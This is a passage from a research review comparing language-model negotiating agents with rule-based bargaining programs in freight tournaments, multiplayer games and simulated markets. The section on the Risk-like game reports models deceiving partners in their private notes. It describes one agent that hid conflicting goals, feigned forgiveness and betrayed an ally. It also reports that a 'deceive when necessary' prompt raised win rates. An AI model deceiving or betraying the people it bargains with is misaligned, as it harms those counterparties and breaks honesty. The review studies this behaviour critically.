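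The other two wins are more meaningful. Qwen2.5 72B got a contract every day and lost $21 on average, while R lost $61. Llama 3.3 70B made about $31 on the days when it had a contract, which is better than R but only about half of what OPT2 and ML2 made.

DeepSeek-R1 70B almost never managed a move, but that is almost no evidence of how well it bargains. The researchers gave each model 90 seconds to respond, and this one took about 92 on average. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists Llama 3.3 70B, the best model in the tournament, as its base. DeepSeek had trained its version on examples of long written reasoning, which takes time to produce. The researchers asked the model to skip the reasoning when it played as a shipper, but it responded no faster.

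A graphics card with more memory might have prevented the problem. The largest models did not fit into the 24 gigabytes on the researchers' card, so they ran partly from slower memory. Even the compressed version of Llama 3.3 70B for Ollama, the software the researchers used, was a 43-gigabyte file at its release (Willison, 2024). Compression on this scale can also make a model somewhat less capable, so the results may understate what the full versions can do.

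### Llama 3.3 70B's high profit

As a shipper, Llama 3.3 70B had the highest average profit of all twelve agents, at $1,264. On the same days, it was $140 ahead of R, $162 ahead of OPT2 and $111 ahead of ML2, but none of these leads was statistically significant.

Luck could easily account for these differences. Each shipper gets a random route every day, and one that has to pay around $900 for transport will make far more than one that has to pay around $2,900, however well they bargain. Comparing agents on the same day doesn't solve this, because their routes may differ. Given how widely the reference prices vary, two equally good shippers would often be more than $100 apart after 40 days.

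The result shows that a general-purpose model can play the shipper without an obvious handicap. This model was the only one that didn't lose significantly to any of the three programs in that role, and it scored far above most other models. But 40 days are too few to show that it bargained better than the programs.

### R as a carrier and as a shipper

R is the weakest hand-designed program only when it plays as a carrier, although De Avila-Armenta and colleagues describe it as their weakest. In their main tournament, nine programs competed on each side for 400 days, and none were language models. These are the results for five of the programs. RL and RL2 learned by trial and error.

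| Program | Carrier score | Rank among carriers | Shipper score | Rank among shippers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML2 | $99 | 1st | $1,039 | 8th |
| RL | $90 | 2nd | $1,125 | 1st |
| OPT2 | $84 | 3rd | $1,056 | 7th |
| RL2 | $29 | 7th | $788 | 9th |
| R | −$46 | 9th | $1,094 | 2nd |

R ranked last among the carriers but second among the shippers, while OPT2 and ML2 ranked near the top as carriers and near the bottom as shippers. The shipper ranking is less reliable, because the top eight did not differ significantly from one another and random routes affect these scores too. Still, R was at least competitive as a shipper, and OPT2's extra calculation gave it no measurable advantage in that role.

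A claim that language models lose to or beat a simple rule therefore needs to specify the rule and the role. Eight of the nine models lost to R as shippers, but only two lost to it as carriers. R accepts deals below a carrier's true reservation value, which one extra line of code could prevent. It is also only one simple rule, and nobody entered MiCRO, which concedes only in response to new offers.

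A second freight study, *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (Nguyen, Wang and Bras, 2026), used a better-adapted concession schedule, although only in two-party talks. Its formula sets offers for a freight broker, who wants to pay a carrier as little as possible. It uses the kind of curve that Faratin and colleagues introduced but sets β according to the price range, so the broker concedes early to secure the deal when the range is narrow and holds out when it is wide. If the broker's target price changes during the talks, the formula adjusts without withdrawing an earlier offer.

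Nguyen and colleagues tested this formula and GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model that set its own prices, against the same five scripted carriers. The model reached a deal in 69.6% of negotiations and the formula in 64.4%, a difference that was not significant. The formula saved more on the deals it made, keeping 69% of the available price range compared with the model's 64%, a significant difference.

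However, the savings figures leave out failed negotiations. The model closed 33% of its negotiations with the most stubborn carrier, while the formula closed 4%, and deals with such carriers tend to be expensive. If each failed negotiation counts as zero savings, the formula averages 0.444 (0.690 × 0.644) and the model 0.447 (0.642 × 0.696), which is almost the same. A lost load may also cost a broker more than paying the maximum price would. But the formula is cheaper to run and always makes the same offer in the same situation. The model withdrew an earlier offer 2.6 times per negotiation on average, though its prompt didn't forbid this.

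### When shippers are scarce

Some of the purpose-built programs failed badly when the market changed. In part of the main tournament, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues removed two of the nine programs from one side so that agents on the other side had to compete for fewer partners. They did this for all 36 possible pairs.

RL had learned to negotiate in isolated two-party talks, where the reward depended only on the final price. As a carrier, it got a contract on 62% of days in the balanced market, but on only 16% when there were just seven shippers. It set high prices, like Carrier L in the earlier example, which lost everything when Shipper T left the market. It had not learned in training that a shipper could agree to a price and then take a cheaper deal elsewhere.

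RL's average score fell from $90 to $41, but it still ranked fifth of nine because the few contracts it got were worth about $250 each. R got a contract on 94% of days in the same market but lost $62 on average.

The researchers trained RL2 against rivals to avoid this problem, and its contract rate stayed above 90% for carriers in every market, but it conceded too much. In one negotiation the researchers traced, it opened as a shipper at about 94% of the most it could pay, and the carrier accepted at once. They attribute this to a flaw in its training, which gave it no information about how its other negotiations were going, so it couldn't learn to respond to them. In the balanced market, it lost significantly to all eight other shippers.

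A program designed or trained for a task may therefore still perform poorly when conditions change. The language models played only in the balanced market of four shippers and four carriers, so it is unknown whether they would perform better under changed conditions.

### Old models and a single prompt

The tournament used older models, which limits what it can show about current ones. Meta released Llama 3.3 70B in December 2024, almost two years before the study came out. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.3 70B* page ranks it 176th of 247 models for general capability. The tournament also included none of the leading closed models.

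Newer models would probably do better. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of two-party supply-chain bargaining, found that more capable models realised more of the available surplus and more reliably avoided contracts that left them worse off. In the freight tournament too, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B did much better than the smaller models. It is harder to predict whether a current model would catch up with OPT2 as a carrier, because OPT2's lead in that role was large.

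A different prompt might also have changed the results, as it did in the six-party games, but de Avila-Armenta and colleagues tried only one. Unless the prompt already said so, telling carriers that any price below the middle of their range counted as a loss might have prevented many of their bad deals. The programs also had the advantage of information on the progress of their other negotiations, while the models' prompt covered only the current one.

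The prices were synthetic as well, so the dollar amounts don't predict what a firm would gain or lose in a real freight market. Real contracts also involve pickup times, penalties for delay and long-term relationships, none of which these agents could discuss.

All four researchers work for Freight Technologies, which develops automated freight-brokering and negotiation software. The company could benefit from evidence that specialised programs outperform general-purpose models. The researchers disclose this and report their own programs' failures in detail. They have also published the code and logs, so others can run the same market with newer models and better prompts.

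## Contests and open-ended games with many players

In most of the games described so far, agreements were binding. Many real agreements rest on promises that can be broken. B might win C's vote for Y-High by promising help with some later project, then never provide it. Researchers can use games that allow such promises to study how agents choose allies, build reputations and betray each other. Structured heuristics are much harder to write for these games, because a program that ranks four deals cannot value a promise or a threat. Researchers have therefore mostly compared language models in these games with one another or with people.

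### One small model, twenty-five scaffolds

The Concordia Contest was part of NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in late 2024. Its software, Concordia, creates text-based worlds that the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest* compares to tabletop role-playing games. Each agent describes in ordinary language what it is trying to do, and a language model acting as game master decides what happens.

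*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports the contest's results. All the agents ran on Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model from Google, and the contestants wrote only the scaffold around it, so a team couldn't win by paying for a better model. The contest drew 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted final entries.

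There were five kinds of scenario. The last column lists the skills that the organisers expected each kind to require.

| Scenario | What the players do | Expected skills |
|---|---|---|
| Haggling | Two to four fruit merchants bargain over prices | Negotiation, calculation |
| State formation | Elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders and win over their own villagers | Negotiation, persuasion |
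| Labor action | Workers decide each day whether to strike or earn their wages | Persuasion, calculation, discouraging antisocial behavior |
| Pub coordination | Friends with different favorite pubs choose where to go, and some pubs close unexpectedly | Persuasion, coordination, handling hidden information, using social networks |
| Reality show | Contestants talk, then play short games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma | Persuasion, calculation, following conventions, discouraging antisocial behavior |

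Teams developed their agents on public versions of these scenarios. The organisers tested the final entries on 14 hidden versions, which had different settings, numbers of players and background characters. In some, copies of the entry filled most of the seats, which tested whether they could keep cooperating when a few of the organisers' agents behaved differently. In others, the entry was in the minority and had to work out how the group behaved and fit in.

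Smith and colleagues call this a zero-shot test because the hidden scenarios were new to the agents. But the teams had tuned their scaffolds on the same five kinds of scenario, so the entries were not strictly zero-shot. Several teams also said that their agents had scored much higher on the public versions, which suggests that the teams had overfitted their scaffolds to those versions.

### Scores for negotiation and persuasion

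The average score was 0.426, where 0 is the lowest score theoretically possible in a scenario and 1 is the highest. Most scenarios averaged below 0.5, but several averaged above it, including one close to 0.9.

A score of 0.426 is hard to interpret because a middling score can come from a very good agreement. In the site-and-price example, A's possible results range from 30 to 100 points, so the 60 points it gets from Y-High would become 0.43 on this scale, even though Y-High is the deal with the largest total surplus. The score also doesn't measure what share of the attainable surplus the players reached.

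The evidence on negotiation is mixed too. Smith and colleagues write that some agents had "moderate success in negotiation tasks" but struggled when they had to persuade others or enforce norms. But in a statistical analysis, they found that requiring negotiation lowered the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points, as did requiring each of persuasion, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behavior.

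The list of skills makes these effects hard to separate. Persuasion appears in every kind of scenario except haggling, so agents that were good at haggling would also look bad at persuasion, and the organisers' "negotiation" label covers tasks as different as a merchant's price talks and an alliance between villages. The evidence is better that persuasion matters for winning, since it was the main ability that distinguished the best entries from the baseline agent.

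Even in haggling, some agents made elementary mistakes. One played an apple seller who said she had paid two coins for each apple, offered them for one and a half coins each, then came down to one and a quarter. If she really had paid two coins, she lost money on every apple, though they were bruised, so selling at a loss may have been better than letting them rot. Smith and colleagues used a language model to summarise the agents' behavior, and its summary praised her patience and called the resulting agreement pragmatic. The entry that played her finished 13th of 26, above the baseline.

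### What the baseline was

According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest*, 15 of the 25 final entries did better than the best baseline or preset agent. This matches the published ranking, where an agent called "rational_agent" comes 16th, behind 15 entries.

Smith and colleagues don't explain how rational_agent worked. It was probably another scaffold around Gemma, because they define the agents under test as a language model combined with a scaffold and report no result for a fixed bargaining rule. The 15 entries therefore most likely beat a simpler language-model agent, so their results aren't evidence of how language models compare with structured heuristics. Many of the leads were also small. Only five entries did significantly better than rational_agent, and most did about as well or significantly worse.

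The organisers also wrote background characters with simple habits, such as being stubborn, always generous, or cooperative only with those who cooperate. These come closer to fixed rules, but they served as partners and opponents for the entries, and Smith and colleagues don't rank them. Among the entries, code_agent was the closest to a structured heuristic. It combined a Python utility function with the model's own reasoning and came eighth.

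The top five entries and rational_agent then played against one another. The table shows their ratings under Elo, a system from chess that turns many pairwise comparisons into one number per player.

| Agent | Rating in the hidden scenarios | Rating in the final |
|---|---|---|
| megamind | 1588 | 1433 |
| fluffyagent | 1577 | 1538 |
| super_agent | 1566 | 1476 |
| taehun_cgcal | 1564 | 1561 |
| loss_aversion_agent | 1562 | 1533 |
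| rational_agent | 1477 | 1459 |

In the hidden scenarios, megamind led rational_agent by 111 Elo points, which by the usual formula means it should win about 65% of the time. It fell below rational_agent in the final, although three other ranking methods put megamind fourth and rational_agent last. The megamind scaffold chose among several personalities to counter each opponent, which perhaps worked better against the organisers' characters than against other strong entries. The winner, taehun_cgcal, looked for common ground among the other agents while considering its own expected profit.

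A program following fixed rules could have taken part in the haggling by choosing prices from a concession schedule and putting them into a stock sentence, and it would never have sold apples below cost. It would have had much more trouble persuading villagers to support an alliance.

### A greedy rule for choosing partners

*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) compares language models with a fixed rule, but only at choosing teams. Six agents sorted themselves into teams to answer questions that required mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. Two agents ran on GPT-4, two on Claude 3 Opus and two on Llama 3 70B, all models from early 2024.

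In each round, the agents said whether they would rather stay in their group or move, and one of them could move. An episode ended when nobody wanted to move, or after 30 rounds. Guo and colleagues call the result stable if no agent would prefer to join another group or work alone. This is a version of Nash stability. It doesn't require the other group to accept the newcomer, so it is a poor fit for most negotiations, where a party can't join a deal unless the others agree.

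They tested their own structured prompt against five baselines, with 400 episodes for each of the six methods.

| How agents chose groups | Stable results | Accuracy on the questions |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 28.3% | 58% |
| Greedy rule: join the group with the highest immediate value per member | 52.1% | 69% |
| Model asked directly | 41.8% | 72% |
| Model told to reason step by step | 58.4% | 75% |
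| Several lines of reasoning, then a majority vote | 62.7% | 77% |
| Structured prompt | 73.2% | 81% |

The structured prompt had the model list each group's abilities, look for gaps and overlaps, estimate how well each group would do, and consider the cost of coordinating before stating a preference. When the researchers repeated a question, models gave the same answer 86% of the time with this prompt and 64% when asked directly. Guo and colleagues think this consistency is the main reason for the more stable groups, since an agent whose preferences keep changing also keeps switching groups. Stability fell as the number of agents grew, from 82.3% with four agents to 57.2% with ten under the structured prompt.

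On these figures, the greedy rule scored higher than a plain zero-shot prompt on stability but lower on accuracy. Every method that involved reasoning scored higher than the rule on both.

However, the results don't fit the study's formula. A group's value is the average of its best scores in the three subjects, minus a coordination cost of 0.15 × k^1.3 for k members, and the members share it equally. The first GPT-4 agent is worth 0.72 − 0.15 = 0.57 alone. The best possible pair is worth 0.75 − 0.37 = 0.38, or 0.19 per member. Even the weakest agent gets 0.51 alone, and larger groups do worse than pairs. All six should therefore work alone, and no other arrangement is stable.

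A greedy rule that followed this formula would reach that arrangement every time, yet Guo and colleagues report a stable result in only 52.1% of its episodes. With the structured prompt, the average group had 2.1 members. One possible explanation for the greedy rule's low score is that they checked stability by asking the models what they preferred, and the answers may not have matched the formula. If so, the score may reflect the models' preferences more than the quality of the rule. Until someone resolves this, the comparison between the rule and the models is weak evidence.

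The agents also had nothing to bargain over, since group members always split the group's value equally, and the published procedure includes no conversation between agents. The study tests the skill of choosing whom to work with, which negotiators need, but not negotiation itself.

### Promises that nobody has to keep

*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lets agents both talk and break promises. In its game, which resembles a small version of *Risk*, four players fight over 12 territories. Each has a secret goal of controlling two particular regions, and the first to do so wins. Players can see only the territories they hold or border.

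Once per turn, a player can open a private conversation of up to eight messages with one rival. The two players can agree to leave each other alone, attack someone together, share information or send troops, but the rules don't enforce these agreements.

Players benefit from cooperating because they can give each other troops. Each turn, a player normally receives two new troops for its own territories and two that it can place only on a rival's territory, which are wasted if it doesn't give them away. Two players who trade these troops each get four new troops per turn instead of two, an advantage over anyone without such a partner. But one of them has to give first, and the other can take the troops and attack.

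O'Neill and colleagues ran 1,136 games, 82 of which had one human player and three language models. The 40 participants were students and faculty at the researchers' university. The models negotiated zero-shot and came from a pool of six, ranging from GPT-4.1 Mini to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers then replayed the human players' starting positions, first with a random mix of the six models and then with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

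| Measure | People | Mix of six models | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Negotiations that led to a deal | 73.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| Deals made without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Promises of troops made, per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Promises of troops received, per deal | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Promises kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |

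(The paper also gives the human deal rate as 83.5% in one place, but either figure is well below the models'.)

People bargained harder than the models. They walked away more often and were promised far more troops than they promised others, while the models promised more troops than they were promised. The difference in counteroffers between people and the mix of models fell just short of significance (p = 0.057). That measure also depends on both parties to a deal, because it counts counteroffers from either side.

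Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most agreeable of all by these measures, yet it won about as often as people did, which is evidence against the idea that the models lose because they are too agreeable. It may have made up for generous deals with better moves on the board, or its deals may have kept rivals from attacking it. Either way, accepting the first offer is not always weak play when a deal's main value may be a few turns of peace.

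### Alliances and betrayals

O'Neill and colleagues call people significantly less reliable partners than the models. That holds for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the difference between people and the mix of models could easily be due to chance (p = 0.43).

Keeping promises and telling the truth also turned out to be different things. The models wrote private notes as they played, and another model used these to judge whether they were deceiving their partners. The mix of models did so in 20.2% of negotiations and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 31.2%, even though Gemini kept more of its promises. An agent can send the troops it promised and still lie about why it wants the alliance. (People wrote no such notes, so there is no comparable figure for them.)

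In one game, the player Yellow hid from Blue that their goals conflicted and allied with both Blue and Green. It then persuaded Blue to attack Green. When Blue betrayed it, Yellow pretended to forgive Blue, rebuilt the alliance, used Blue's support, and finally betrayed Blue to win on turn 17.

People also opened talks with more opponents per game, averaging 1.94 compared with 1.60 for the mix of models, and were more likely to negotiate with the same players they attacked. Gemini 3.1 Pro was close to people on both measures.

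### Prompts that raised the win rate

Based on these differences, O'Neill and colleagues tried to improve the models' play by adding a sentence or two of advice to one agent's prompt. They ran it from 162 starting positions. In a separate test, they barred one agent from negotiating.

| Change to one agent | Games won | Deals made without a counteroffer | Negotiations with deception | Promises kept |
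|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 68.5% | 21.1% | 70.6% |
| Make ambitious demands | 30.9% | 51.5% | 30.3% | 63.9% |
| Ask for troops | 30.9% | 55.2% | 22.9% | 69.6% |
| Deceive when necessary | 32.7% | 60.6% | 83.0% | 62.2% |
| Keep to one partner | 16.7% | 66.9% | 7.4% | 77.0% |
| No negotiation | 12.3% | – | – | – |

The three successful prompts did about equally well. Telling the agent to deceive, rather than to bargain harder, produced the highest win rate, but the difference between 30.9% and 32.7% is only three wins in 162 games.

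The gains are less certain than they look. Each was significant on its own, but none would be after a simple correction for testing three prompts (the deception prompt comes closest, at p = 0.051). All three comparisons also use the same 36 wins by the unmodified agent, which won slightly less often than the four-player average of about 25%. If that was bad luck, all three prompts look better than they are. Still, all three raised the win rate by a similar amount, which would be a little surprising if none of them worked.

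If the effect is real, much of the models' weakness in this game came from how they chose to bargain, since one extra instruction was enough to change it. This doesn't mean everyone should use such prompts, because only one player can win. If all four had the same advice, their average win rate would not change, and the game has no measure of surplus that could show whether the group was better off.

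Deception probably also helps a player more in these games than it would in business. The games lasted about eight rounds on average, and nothing carried over from one game to the next. A supplier that lies to its customers may have to deal with them, and with everyone they talk to, for years.

O'Neill and colleagues did not include a rule-based player. A program could handle the moves, because the board is small and dice decide the battles with known odds. The result for the agent that couldn't negotiate suggests how much a program would be handicapped by silence. That agent won only 12.3% of its games, a little over half as many as the same kind of agent won when it could talk (p = 0.013). Better tactics might overcome that handicap. Otherwise the program would need a way to make promises and judge those of other players, as in hybrids like Cicero, which combined a planning program with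 a language model to play the board game *Diplomacy*.

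## Market simulations with the models of 2026

Most direct comparisons between language models and bargaining programs used models from 2023 or 2024. The 2026 studies test much stronger models but rarely include a bargaining program for comparison. Instead, they simulate small markets and compare the agents' gains with the maximum possible. In one of these markets, we can still work out what a very simple rule would have earned.

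### An auction with three buyers and three sellers

An agent that bargains for someone needs to know that person's limits, as the Claude agents did when they made 186 deals for employees in Anthropic's *Project Deal*. It is less obvious whether the other side should know them too. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. The models took part in an auction, exchanged goods and haggled over a price, usually against copies of themselves. They negotiated zero-shot, with reasoning effort set to low and instructions to maximise their own gain.

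In the auction, each of three buyers wants one unit of a good, and each of three sellers can supply one. All six name a price at the same time, once, without talking. A buyer can't bid more than the unit is worth to it, and a seller can't ask for less than its cost. The clearing rule then decides who trades:

1. It ranks the bids from highest to lowest and the asking prices from lowest to highest.
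2. It pairs the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the second-highest with the second-lowest, and so on.
3. A pair trades at the midpoint of its two prices if the bid is at least as high as the asking price.
4. Trading stops at the first pair whose bid is too low.

The researchers ran the same 30 markets with three levels of disclosure. At the lowest level, traders know only their own value or cost. "Coarse" disclosure adds a ranking of buyers by value and of sellers by cost, but no numbers, so nobody can tell whether a given buyer's value exceeds a given seller's cost. Full disclosure adds every exact value and cost.

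The table shows the share of attainable surplus that five of the models realised.

| Model | Coarse disclosure | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

Nine of the ten models did worse with full disclosure than with coarse. Only Gemini 3.7 Flash did better.

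The models' prices still put the traders in almost exactly the right order. If every profitable pair had traded, each model's group would have realised more than 99% of the attainable surplus. Trades failed because the right buyers and sellers, though matched, named prices too far apart. With full disclosure, sellers asked for more above their costs in every model's group, and buyers bid further below their values in nine of the ten. The losses were largest in markets where even the least valuable worthwhile trade offered a large gain, perhaps because the traders had more to bargain over.

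Erdogan and colleagues found the same effect when one model ran the buyers and another ran the sellers. They tested all six pairings of four models, and every pairing did worse with full disclosure, by 5 to 15 percentage points.

### What truthful bids would earn

Suppose the three buyers value the good at $90, $70 and $50, and the sellers' costs are $30, $45 and $60. If everyone names their true value or cost, the first pair trades at $60 and the second at $57.50. The third pair doesn't trade because the seller's cost is higher than the buyer's value. The two trades create $60 and $25 of surplus, for a total of $85, which is the most this market can produce.

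Now suppose that all six traders try for a better price.

| Pair | Value | Cost | Possible gain | Bid | Asking price | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $90 | $30 | $60 | $60 | $55 | Trade at $57.50 |
| Second | $70 | $45 | $25 | $50 | $58 | No trade |
| Third | $50 | $60 | −$10 | $40 | $75 | No trade |

The group realises $60 of a possible $85, or 71%, although the ranking has paired everyone correctly.

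If all six traders were programmed always to name their true value or cost, which takes one line of code, they would therefore realise 100% of the attainable surplus in each of these markets, whatever the level of disclosure. The models in the table fell short of that by 1 to 6 percentage points with coarse disclosure and 8 to 38 points with full disclosure.

However, the models were instructed to maximise their own gain, and honesty does not always do that. If the other five traders are truthful, the $90 buyer can bid $51, which ranks it second and matches it with the $45 seller. It then pays $48 and gains $42 instead of $30. The group's total gain is still $85, because the $70 buyer now trades with the $30 seller, but the group loses when every trader misreports in this way.

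Being the only honest trader can also help or hurt. If the $90 buyer in the table switches to a truthful bid while the others keep shading theirs, it pays $72.50 instead of $57.50. If the $70 buyer switches instead, it moves into first place, pays $62.50 and gains $7.50, up from nothing. The $90 buyer then trades with the second seller, and the group's total returns to $85. It is therefore hard to guess how truthful programs would do in a market full of language models, and Erdogan and colleagues did not test this.

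### Why nobody settled on a price

With full disclosure, self-interested traders could have avoided the loss too. In the example, exactly two buyers and two sellers want to trade at any price between $50 and $60. If all four name $55, both trades go through, and none of them can do better by changing its price alone, because a lower bid or a higher asking price would lose the trade. A short program could calculate the midpoint of that range and submit it as a price.

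The buyers would prefer to settle on $50 and the sellers on $60, and if each side names its favorite price, nobody trades. Something like this seems to have happened to Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. Full disclosure gave the models enough information to make every worthwhile trade, so their losses were not the unavoidable losses from private information that Myerson and Satterthwaite described. More reasoning might have led them to a common price, but we can't tell from runs at low effort.

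A famous older result seems to make the models look even worse. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993), the economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder filled a market with programs that named random prices but could not trade at a loss. The programs realised nearly all of the attainable surplus, about as much as human traders did.

But their auction was continuous. Traders kept making new offers, and a trade took place whenever a bid met an asking price, so a bad offer lost a trader little more than time. In a one-shot auction, random prices would do badly. With only the $90 buyer and the $30 seller, for example, a random bid between $0 and $90 would meet a random asking price between $30 and $100 only 29% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5's 64% is therefore not comparable to the random traders' near-perfect score, because the models had only one attempt.

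### The same disclosures between two agents

When two agents exchange goods, exact information about each other's preferences can help one of them take more while the pair gains less. In Erdogan and colleagues' main exchange game, each agent holds several units of one good and a single unit of another, and prefers the good that the other agent has plenty of. They have eight messages to agree on a swap. Under coarse disclosure, each agent learns which good the other prefers, and under full disclosure it also learns by how much.

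Here is an example with values from their set. A has three units of X and one of Y, and B has one of X and three of Y. A values X at 45 and Y at 55, so it only slightly prefers Y. B values X at 95 and Y at 5.

| Trade | A's gain | B's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three X for three Y | 30 | 270 | 300 |
| One X for three Y | 120 | 80 | 200 |

If A knows only that B prefers X, an even swap is the natural proposal. If A knows B's exact values, it can see that B would still gain by giving up three Y for one X. A then earns four times as much, and the total falls by a third.

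GPT-6 Sol's share of the attainable surplus fell from 97.7% with coarse disclosure to 90.8% with full disclosure, and GPT-5.1's fell from 97.2% to 88.4%, though both models were already close to the maximum with coarse disclosure. Claude Sonnet 5's share rose from 72.1% to 85.6%, and GPT-6 Luna's rose from 68.9% to 79.0%, so exact values mainly helped these two models find a better trade.

Finding a trade also gets harder with more goods. With ten goods instead of two, full disclosure raised the gains of nine of the ten models, with GPT-5.1 going from 63.8% to 80.4%. In Qian and colleagues' earlier chip game, GPT-4o similarly fell further behind the Bayesian agents as the number of colors grew.

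It also matters who receives the information. In another version, a third copy of the model proposed a trade meant to maximise the total, and the two agents could only accept or refuse. When this mediator was given everyone's exact values, it came close to the maximum. In the same markets, giving those values to the agents had made direct talks less efficient.

In the haggling game, a seller and a buyer bargain over one item. Erdogan and colleagues scored a deal at price p, for a buyer's value v and a seller's cost c, as

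4(v − p)(p − c) / (v − c)²

The score is 1 for an even split of the surplus and 0 if there is no deal. If the buyer values the item at $90 and the seller's cost is $30, a price of $60 scores 1 and a price of $85 scores 0.31, although both deals create $60 of surplus.

With six messages, full disclosure lowered Grok 4.7's average on this score from 0.71 to 0.17. But its agreement rate rose from 80% to 100%, so the pairs realised all of the available surplus instead of only part of it. They divided it very unevenly, mostly in favor of whoever spoke first. Sellers got 98.7% of the surplus when they opened and 17.4% when they responded. Whether full disclosure made Grok a worse negotiator depends on whether the total surplus or its division matters more.

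Even the newer models sometimes made simple mistakes. In 13 of 270 haggling sessions, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a price that would have lost it money, and the program blocked the deal. One buyer tried to accept $55 for an item it valued at $41.40, even though it had concluded in its private notes that it should refuse. None of these attempts happened in sessions with full disclosure.

### Markets where the agents can talk

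*From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents AgenticPay, a set of simulated markets where agents talk before they trade. Buyers and sellers negotiate over shop goods, meals, taxi rides and apartments, and must agree on the price and several other terms, such as the delivery time or the length of a lease. Some of the 160 tasks have one buyer and one seller, while others have several buyers, several sellers or both. A light scaffold had the agents write down a guess at the other side's limit before each message.

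Liu and colleagues' main score ranges up to 100. For a deal in round t, it is

0.99^(t − 1) × (20 + 80 × 4 × b × s)

where b and s are the buyer's and seller's gains as shares of the largest surplus available. An even split of the whole surplus in the first round scores 100. An even split of two thirds of it scores 56, and a nine-to-one split of all of it scores 49, so a low score can mean a small total or a lopsided one.

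| Model | One buyer, one seller | Several buyers or sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.3 | 40.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.8 | 35.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.3 | 34.6 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 30.9 | 23.2 |
| InternVL3 38B | 31.5 | 20.0 |

Every model scored lower in the larger markets. For GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the drop is about the size of the usual variation between runs, so it may not be real. For Gemini and the two open-weight models, the drop is too large to dismiss as variation between runs.

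Part of the drop may come from the scoring. In a market with several buyers or sellers, Liu and colleagues measure a deal against the best deal that any pair could have made. Suppose a buyer could create $100 of surplus with one seller and $80 with another. If it picks the second and they split all $80 evenly, the deal scores 71, although neither of them bargained badly. The lower scores therefore mix weaker bargaining with worse choices of partner. (Choosing a partner is a real skill in a market, but it is a different one.)

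The agents nearly always reached a deal, and their agreed contracts captured between 57% and 67% of the largest possible surplus on average. The averages over all tasks are lower, from 29% to 54%, because failed talks and contracts that left one side worse off count as zero. Few talks ran out of time, so many of the agreed contracts probably left one side worse off. For InternVL3, the gap between the two averages suggests that the share of such contracts could be around four in ten.

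AgenticPay includes no rule-based negotiator, though one would suit it fairly well because every contract has a fixed list of terms with public limits. MiCRO would not get far down its list of offers in 20 rounds, but a negotiator following a concession schedule would reach its minimum in time and would never accept a contract that lost it money.

Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace (Bansal and colleagues, 2025) is a larger simulation in which customers' agents search for businesses and buy from them. It tests how agents choose a seller more than how they bargain, and Liu and colleagues' comparison of the two simulations lists no contracts with several terms for it. Bansal and colleagues reported that the models strongly favored the first offer they received, so businesses gained more by replying quickly than by making a better offer. A program that waited for all the offers and took the best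 would not have this problem.

Having many suppliers to choose from can also make up for some weak bargaining. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), 18 models each ran a simulated business and bought stock from suppliers. None got prices down to the suppliers' costs. Claude Opus 4.7 captured the largest share of the range between the highest and lowest possible prices, at 81%, and Kimi K2.6 the smallest, at 60%. But the models bought little from the suppliers who conceded least. The toughest type made up 11% of the honest suppliers and received less than 5% of the money spent with honest suppliers.

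The models were worse at using the prices they had already negotiated. When they bought the same item from the same supplier again, 16 of the 18 models paid more than would be expected if their own past prices were put in random order.

### Two-party tests against a benchmark and against people

In two-party talks, recent models come close to the theoretical maximum when delay carries no penalty. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* had nine models bargain over a supply contract. A seller can make a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer can resell it for $60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will be high or low. They have ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment.

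The benchmark is a Bayesian equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which each side's play is the best response to the other's, given that side's beliefs about demand. A program computed this equilibrium for the same conditions but never bargained against the models. The table groups the models into flagships such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, a middle tier, and an older or smaller tier that includes GPT-4o mini.

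| Negotiator | Surplus realised | Surplus after the cost of delay | Rounds | Deals that lost one side money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian benchmark | 100% | 96.4% | 1.25 | – |
| Flagship models | 98.9% | 65.3% | 3.25 | 0.0% |
| Middle tier | 96.4% | 68.0% | 2.93 | 0.6% |
| Lowest tier | 91.0% | 65.4% | 2.75 | 19.2% |

The flagship models realised almost all the possible gains from trade and made no loss-making deals, but they took more rounds than the weaker models, which cancelled their advantage when delay reduced the value of a deal. If a party values a gain in the next round at 90% of the same gain now, a deal in round three keeps 81% of its value for that party. In some conditions one side's rate was only 40%, so a deal in round three kept 16% of its value for that side.

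The study treats the figures after delay as a stress test, which seems right because two programs can exchange messages in seconds. A third round therefore costs a real firm almost nothing unless a person has to approve each offer. A benchmark that settles in the first or second round has a large advantage only where waiting is expensive.

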